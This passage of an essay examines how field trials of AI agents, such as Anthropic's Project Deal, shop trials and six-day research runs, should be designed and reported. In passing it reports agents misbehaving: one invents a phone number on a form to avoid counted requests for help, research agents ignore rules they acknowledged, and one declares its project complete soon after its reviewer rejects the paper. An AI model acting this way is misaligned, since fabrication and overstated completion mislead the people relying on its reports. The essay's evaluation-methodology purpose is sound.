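The median price was $12, so a difference of $2.50 matters. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent representing the same seller sold it to the same buyer for $38. The evidence is strongest for the effect on the number of deals, the only one here that meets the 0.005 threshold. The price estimates are less certain because an item has a price only if it sells, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have both found better opportunities and bargained better.

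Participants did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 survey respondents who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This split could easily be chance, but the test could also have missed a moderate preference, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus to reach the usual 5% threshold. The deals in those runs were also never carried out, and participants might have examined a low price for a bicycle more closely if they had to hand it over.

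The results show the advantage of having a better agent than other people have, but not what would happen if everyone upgraded. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers, so part of one person's gain was another's loss. The all-Opus Run A produced 186 of the four runs' 782 deals, slightly fewer than the average of about 199 in the other three. Opus agents may therefore have taken deals from Haiku agents without increasing trade overall, though one run is weak evidence.

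Anthropic let people choose their own bargaining instructions, which makes its conclusions about instructions weaker than its conclusions about models. It found no clear benefit from telling an agent to be aggressive, but people who gave that instruction also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Anthropic had to adjust for this difference, which would not have been necessary if it had assigned the instructions at random.

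### Missing comparisons, hidden help and interested organizers

Without a human comparison, it can be hard to tell whether an agent did badly because of its own limits or because the job was hard, as at Andon Market. Even a rough human figure helps. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of the game Pokémon Red in an early trial, whereas most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours.

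Unrecorded help makes an agent look more capable than it is. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a long research project. The researchers gave the agent five example directions, and its later hypotheses included adaptations of all five. Without the list, a reader might have credited the agent with those ideas. Summaries by outsiders can omit such help. Kapoor and colleagues' survey of ten trials describes the human role in the AI Village as setup only, although the organizers told the agents to stop looking for a venue and hold their event in a park.

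People also act differently when they know they are in an experiment. One participant in Project Deal told Claude to be nice and avoid haggling because the other traders were coworkers. Strangers might have bargained harder. Agents may react similarly. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would count its avoidable requests for help. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, and the team suspects that this instruction encouraged it to do so.

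Organizers often have an interest in the result. Anthropic sells access to its leading models, so it benefits from a finding that people with a stronger model get better deals. Andon Labs gains publicity whether its shop succeeds or fails. The bias can also run against AI. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to runaway superintelligence, and a failed research agent fits that view.

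The organizers tried to limit hindsight bias by collecting predictions from 12 collaborators before the main runs. Predictions written down in advance make it harder for organizers to claim later that they expected the result all along. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper reviewers would at least weakly accept. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, but the agents completed nearly all the engineering without help.

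### Whether field trials should count in judging generality

Kapoor and colleagues recommend field trials to find the most that current agents can do under favourable conditions. Much of their reasoning also applies to the broader question of whether an AI system is general, meaning that it can do most of the work people do.

Long trials reveal failures that short tests miss, because an hour-long test gives an agent little chance to forget an instruction or misjudge a week's budget. In Kirgis and colleagues' six-day runs, the agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore the question and later ignored them. Both final papers broke the page limit. The two Opus agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper. The GPT-5.6 agent, by contrast, spent its $3,000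 too quickly, running out in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Kapoor and colleagues also worry that developers can train models for benchmark tasks. It is much harder to train a model for a shop where people keep inventing new tricks.

One objection to field trials is that they are expensive to repeat. Running the compiler project 100 times would cost about $2 million. With only a few runs, chance can outweigh the difference between two agents, so Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials cannot cleanly rank models. The trials also cannot be repeated exactly. For example, the code of Carlini's compiler is now public, so a future model may have seen it in training. The statistician David Donoho credits shared benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they give separate groups the same target to work towards, which field trials do not.

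Results also go out of date quickly. The study Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026 already lacked Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, which they could not test because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

These are good reasons not to rank agents by their field trials, but weaker reasons to ignore the trials when judging generality. Generality is a claim about many kinds of work, so success at one job supports it only slightly, while a clear failure at ordinary work counts heavily against it. Opus 4.6 published an app with a single avoidable human intervention. Opus 4.8, a newer model in the same scaffold, could not adequately answer either research question. Someone who had seen only one of these trials would have badly misjudged what such agents can do.

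A sensible test of generality would use benchmarks to cover many tasks cheaply, and long trials in several unrelated jobs to look for failures that take days to appear. A failure should count only if a competent person in the same position would have avoided it and current models still fail in the same way. Luna's lost handbook meets the first condition, but it counts only if newer models still make such mistakes.

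### What a trial report should contain

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published trial of this kind lacked at least one basic element, such as a record of human help or public logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) checked 24 systems that do research and found that 88% stated where people could step in, but only 67% disclosed the number of attempts and how the developers chose which to report. Only 38% released execution traces or the random seeds needed for a rerun.

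For others to use a trial, its report should include at least:

- The versions of the model and scaffold. A provider can change the model behind a name, so the method in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the name the researchers requested and the one the provider reported. The scaffold matters as much. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the same model produced only plans with a weak scaffold and usable results with a strong one.
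- A log of human help, with the time, the reason and what the person did. The app trial had five interventions, and the team blamed four of them on Apple's rules or a software crash. Readers can dispute that judgment because the team recorded each one.
- A comparison, such as a person doing the same job, an older model, or the same agent without a new tool.
- An outcome fixed in advance. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) saves its plans before each experiment, in a record that it can add to but not rewrite. A shop could commit to reporting its profit on a set date, after wages, rent and the AI bill.
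- Several runs where possible, and in any case the number of attempts, including those that failed.

Reports should also include costs and full logs. Kapoor and colleagues put Cursor's browser at about three billion tokens and $10,000 to $50,000, while Cursor itself reported trillions of tokens. The figures may cover different amounts of work, but nobody can judge the browser's value while they are so far apart. The team found the invented phone number only because they went back through the agent's logs.

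Most of this takes little time or money. Setting up the app trial, including its logging, took about eight hours of people's time and $50. Repeated runs and a human comparison are expensive, and a company with one shop may be unable to afford either. It can still publish the model versions, the log of human help and a target set before opening day.
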